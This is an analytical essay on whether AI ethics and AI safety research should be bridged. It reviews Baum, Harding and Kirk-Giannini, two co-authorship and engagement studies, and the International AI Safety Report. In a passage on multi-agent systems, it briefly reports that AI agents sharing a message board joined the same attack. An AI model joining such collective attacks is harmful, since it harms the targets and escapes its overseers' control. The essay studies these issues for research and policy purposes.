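In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argue that people concerned with the long term should care about present problems, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect later outcomes, and that people concerned with the short term could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

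Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this influence might work. Lawyers who deal with self-driving cars learn technical details that will help them with later systems. Governments that regulate present AI need staff who understand it, and those staff can also advise on more advanced AI. Professional norms can last even longer. If AI researchers come to regard benefiting society as part of their job, they may still do so when today's long-term problems become immediate.

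Bad precedents can last too, which makes it more important to get present rules right. Baum suggests that laws could survive technical change if legislators wrote them in general terms, such as a duty to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. But such a law would last mainly because it leaves so much undecided. For example, a court would still have to decide what counts as beneficial when a hiring tool meets one standard of fairness and fails another.

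Supporters of a united front also cite historical cases. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on common standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few shared policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, which shaped how outsiders saw their field. These cases make the claim plausible, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often unity affects the outcome.

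### Questions that need several disciplines

If a hospital uses software to decide which patients to see first, doctors and ethicists have to say whether it should save the most lives or the most years of life. Engineers and statisticians can test whether it meets that goal. If the software sends home a patient who then dies, lawyers have to work out whether the hospital or the developer is responsible.

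Russell and colleagues called for interdisciplinary research in 2015, and Irving and Askell later asked social scientists to help study human judges of AI debates. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, add that safety and ethics researchers each have methods the other group needs. Interpretability research from AI safety could make bias audits more thorough, as Karvonen and Marks's work on hiring suggests. Participatory design from AI ethics could help scalable oversight better reflect the human values it is supposed to enforce.

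It does not follow that these people should form one field. Building a bridge takes engineers, geologists and lawyers, who can work together without merging their professions. They need a shared project and enough knowledge of one another's work to notice when a decision in one area affects another.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Baum calls the two camps presentists and futurists, and thinks they disagree deeply. Presentists want to work on actual systems and avoid speculation, partly because they could lose the respect of other scientists by speculating. Many futurists start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Because far more people may live in the future than live now, they give priority to whatever could affect the distant future. Baum notes the irony that the same principle leads one person to oppose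 racial bias in sentencing and another to ignore it in favour of long-term issues.

He therefore proposes dividing people instead into *societalists*, who think AI should be developed for its effects on society, and *intellectualists*, who think it should be developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then work together on professional norms, policy and technical research that is useful in both the short and long term. His example of such research is the set of problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, which drew praise from both presentists and futurists.

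The proposal identifies common ground, but the new division leaves out people who develop AI for profit. Roytburg and Miller argue that market forces strongly favour capability over restraint. If so, persuading individual researchers to care about society will achieve less than Baum hoped, because their employers have to compete.

Constitutional lawyers call this kind of cooperation an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people adopt a rule or policy without agreeing on why it is right. Such agreements are most useful when a practical problem is urgent and nobody can settle the underlying disagreement soon. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies accepted.

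A law requiring companies to keep records of what their AI systems do could work the same way. One supporter might want the records so that rejected job applicants can appeal, and another so that investigators can find out what an agent did before it attacked another company. Both can vote for the law without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Their reasons would matter again once somebody had to fill in the details. An applicant needs access to her own file, while a security investigator may want every file kept for years and hidden from the public. On some questions, the two sets of reasons support opposite policies from the start. One example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People worried about misuse want to restrict the most capable ones because nobody can recall them, while those worried about concentrated power may want more of them so that a few companies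 do not control the technology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that this dispute depends on how much centralised control over AI is justified. An agreement that avoids discussing reasons cannot resolve it.

### What counts as AI safety

Whether researchers need to merge two fields depends partly on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions.

| Definition | What belongs to AI safety | What it leaves out |
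|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems | Work with other aims, such as justice for people whom AI has already harmed |
| Catastrophic Conception | Research mainly or only on catastrophic harm from future systems | Most work on bias, privacy, misinformation and economic harm |
| Engineering Conception | Research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical work on what advanced AI might want, and many proposals for regulation |

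Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often act as if one of the narrower definitions were true. The choice of definition affects whom governments consult, what conferences accept and which projects get money. They therefore ask which definition would be best to adopt, and judge each by whether it explains what the field's main projects have in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

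The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because most technical research uses existing models. For example, a study of how to make a model resist malicious inputs has no special connection to extinction. It counts as AI safety under this definition only if its results will also hold for much more advanced systems. If two teams ran the same experiment and only one mentioned future systems, only that team would be doing AI safety.

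Their argument on the second test is weaker. They imagine one research community that chooses projects solely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and two others that first exclude some projects because of their subject or method. The first community prevents more harm because they defined it as the one that chooses best. A real community with a broad definition might still choose what is fashionable or easy to publish.

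Even researchers who tried to choose projects by merit would disagree about which ones have the most merit. Suppose one project would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by a thousandth of its current level, and another would prevent 1,000 deaths from faulty medical software. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% expects the first project to save 400,000 lives and should fund it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million expects that project to save eight lives and should fund the medical work instead. A shared definition of the field would get these two people talking to each other, but it wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

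Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that a broad definition would take resources from work on catastrophe. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its funding if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it would not prevent more harm, so their reply may do little to reassure people who expect a catastrophe.

The broad definition would also leave out part of AI ethics. When a court uses a secret risk score, a defendant may have a right to an explanation even if the explanation prevents no future harm. Questions about who may legitimately use such power are hard to express as questions about harm. Even so, the Safety Conception describes the research best of the three, because researchers don't have to predict a catastrophe for their work to count.

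Some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical recommendations are more ambitious. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and they think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

### Who writes papers with whom

In practice, safety and ethics research are far from forming one interdisciplinary field. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed otherwise.

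Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links between co-authors joined people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the division is part of the research community's structure, not just its rhetoric.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But an author with only safety papers cannot have written one with an author who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would need both labels. To find any links between the two sides, the calculation must have assigned authors with a mixed record to one side, presumably the one they lean towards. Such authors make up 51% of those with two or more papers.

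Some of the similarity between co-authors is also automatic, because their labels come from the papers they wrote. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling removes this effect from those networks but not from the real data.

They also report that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors, the figure was still 52.9%. This concentration therefore comes mostly from a few people having very many co-authors, as in any large research area, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

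Another result suggests a modest separation between safety and ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly less likely to be connected to one another than to safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed communities.

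The 9.5% figure depends on the study's word lists. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan decisions could count as mixed without mentioning any concern about advanced AI. A paper that connects the two fields in unusual words could count as pure. The choice of conferences also matters, since the study excludes preprints, where much safety research first appears. The study is good evidence that most papers use the terms of one community, but weaker evidence that the researchers themselves are divided.

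### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the arguments in 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 come from the two main AI ethics conferences. The other 1,780 come from an existing collection of safety research and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints. A language model read each paper, in full where possible, and scored it from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so the combinations of high and low scores give four modes of engagement.

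| Mode | Engages with the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The study classifies 95.4% of the papers with an available full text as "disengagement". The scores don't measure intent, although the name suggests a deliberate refusal. A paper on a faster way to spot manipulated images, for example, falls into this group because its subject gives it no reason to discuss ethics. Most papers in any specialised field probably ignore neighbouring fields, and the study doesn't compare its result with other pairs of fields, such as two branches of medicine.

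Safety papers mentioned ethics more often (40%) than ethics papers mentioned safety (25%), though usually only in passing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears of losing control depend on AI having abilities that deployed systems often lack.

The fields overlap most often on human values. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper starts from a method in safety research, such as training a reward model, and discusses whose values the model should learn. Researchers in both fields also study interpretability and governance, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations that help the people a decision affects, and rules that make somebody liable. Safety researchers more often want to monitor and control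 a model and make sure it is reliable.

Research on technical robustness is almost entirely separate. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to deliberate attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. This gap matters because safeguards can conflict. For example, a defence against attacks may harm a minority, and the people best placed to find out whether it does are hardly working on the question together.

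Another gap concerns many AI systems acting at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this that connected the two fields, though both have good reason to study it. When many employers used the same company's hiring software, some applicants were turned down everywhere, and when OpenAI's agents shared a message board, hundreds joined the same attack. Testing one decision or one agent at a time would not have revealed either problem.

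The language model's scores are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree on 80% of papers and chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.5. The first check gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the explanation persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second pair no longer measures independent agreement.

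The check also included only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. Even with no mistakes among those 100, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%, or about 100 missed papers, which is more than all the bridging papers the researchers found. The exact number of bridging papers is therefore quite uncertain, but the broad result holds because disengagement would still be above 92%.

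Together, the two studies suggest that many researchers work on subjects from both fields but rarely write about how they are related. Neither study tested whether this separation leads to worse research or more harm. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same problem to mixed teams and single-field teams, then having outsiders judge the solutions without knowing who wrote them.

### Reasons to keep the fields apart

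Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the communities on particular problems, but doubt that merging them or their philosophies would always be feasible or desirable. Separate groups can pursue different ideas without first agreeing on a common framework. Confrontation can also be productive, because it forces people to defend assumptions their own colleagues share.

A merged field could make unusual work harder to publish. Suppose a conference accepts a paper only if two reviewers approve, and only 20% of reviewers consider interviews with affected people good evidence. If the conference picks reviewers at random, a paper based on such interviews has a 4% chance of getting two reviewers who accept that evidence. At a separate conference where most reviewers use interviews themselves, they would judge the same paper on how well the interviews were conducted. Roytburg and Miller propose mixed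 review panels, but these would help only if the organisers also matched reviewers to methods.

Unequal power is a related concern. If a company merged a safety team of 40 with an ethics team of 10, the larger group would probably set the agenda, and the company could later cut ethics work without closing a department, which outsiders would find harder to notice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see a danger in the present arrangement, since a company that defines safety as preventing future catastrophes can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Publishing staff numbers for each kind of work would help with both problems, whether or not a company merges its teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say funding may be a primary cause of the hostility between the fields, but they did not study it, and the size of its effect is unknown.

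Researchers may also adopt the other field's language without its methods. Among papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, 42% to 50% discussed discrimination and related harms, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% dealt with ways of making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. Some authors may mention discrimination to show breadth and leave the work of reducing it to others, but these differences are only weak evidence of that because they were not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

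Shared tests could avoid some of these drawbacks, because researchers can use them without joining one community. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark in which a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat groups fairly. The benchmark would have to report the two scores separately, because averaging them would hide the conflict it is meant to expose. A model that scored 95 for resistance and 55 for fairness would have the same average as one that scored 75 on both.

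### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most prominent attempt to cover many kinds of harm in one document. Roytburg and Miller cite its January 2025 edition when they criticise such reports for concentrating on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias and fairness. They make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but does not address long-term catastrophe.

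The 2025 edition does not entirely deserve the criticism. Its contributors included Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and Deborah Raji, who is known for auditing AI systems for bias. It had a section on bias, which it grouped with loss of control as a way AI can malfunction, and it covered privacy, copyright and the environment.

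The criticism fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026* better. This edition keeps the same three groups of risks but covers fewer subjects.

| Group | Main subjects in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, effects on human autonomy |

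The report groups risks by how harm comes about, not by when it is likely to happen, so fraud that criminals already commit with AI appears beside weapons that nobody has yet used it to help build. Studying the effects on jobs requires economists as much as studying loss of control requires computer scientists. In this respect the report does what Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked for. But bias no longer has its own section, because this edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

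A narrower scope is defensible for a report that has to keep up with fast-moving technology, and other bodies can review the evidence on discrimination. But it makes connections between subjects easier to miss. Employers now use general-purpose models to screen applicants, so a section on jobs that covers how many people AI replaces, but not which applicants it rejects, leaves out part of AI's effect on who gets work.
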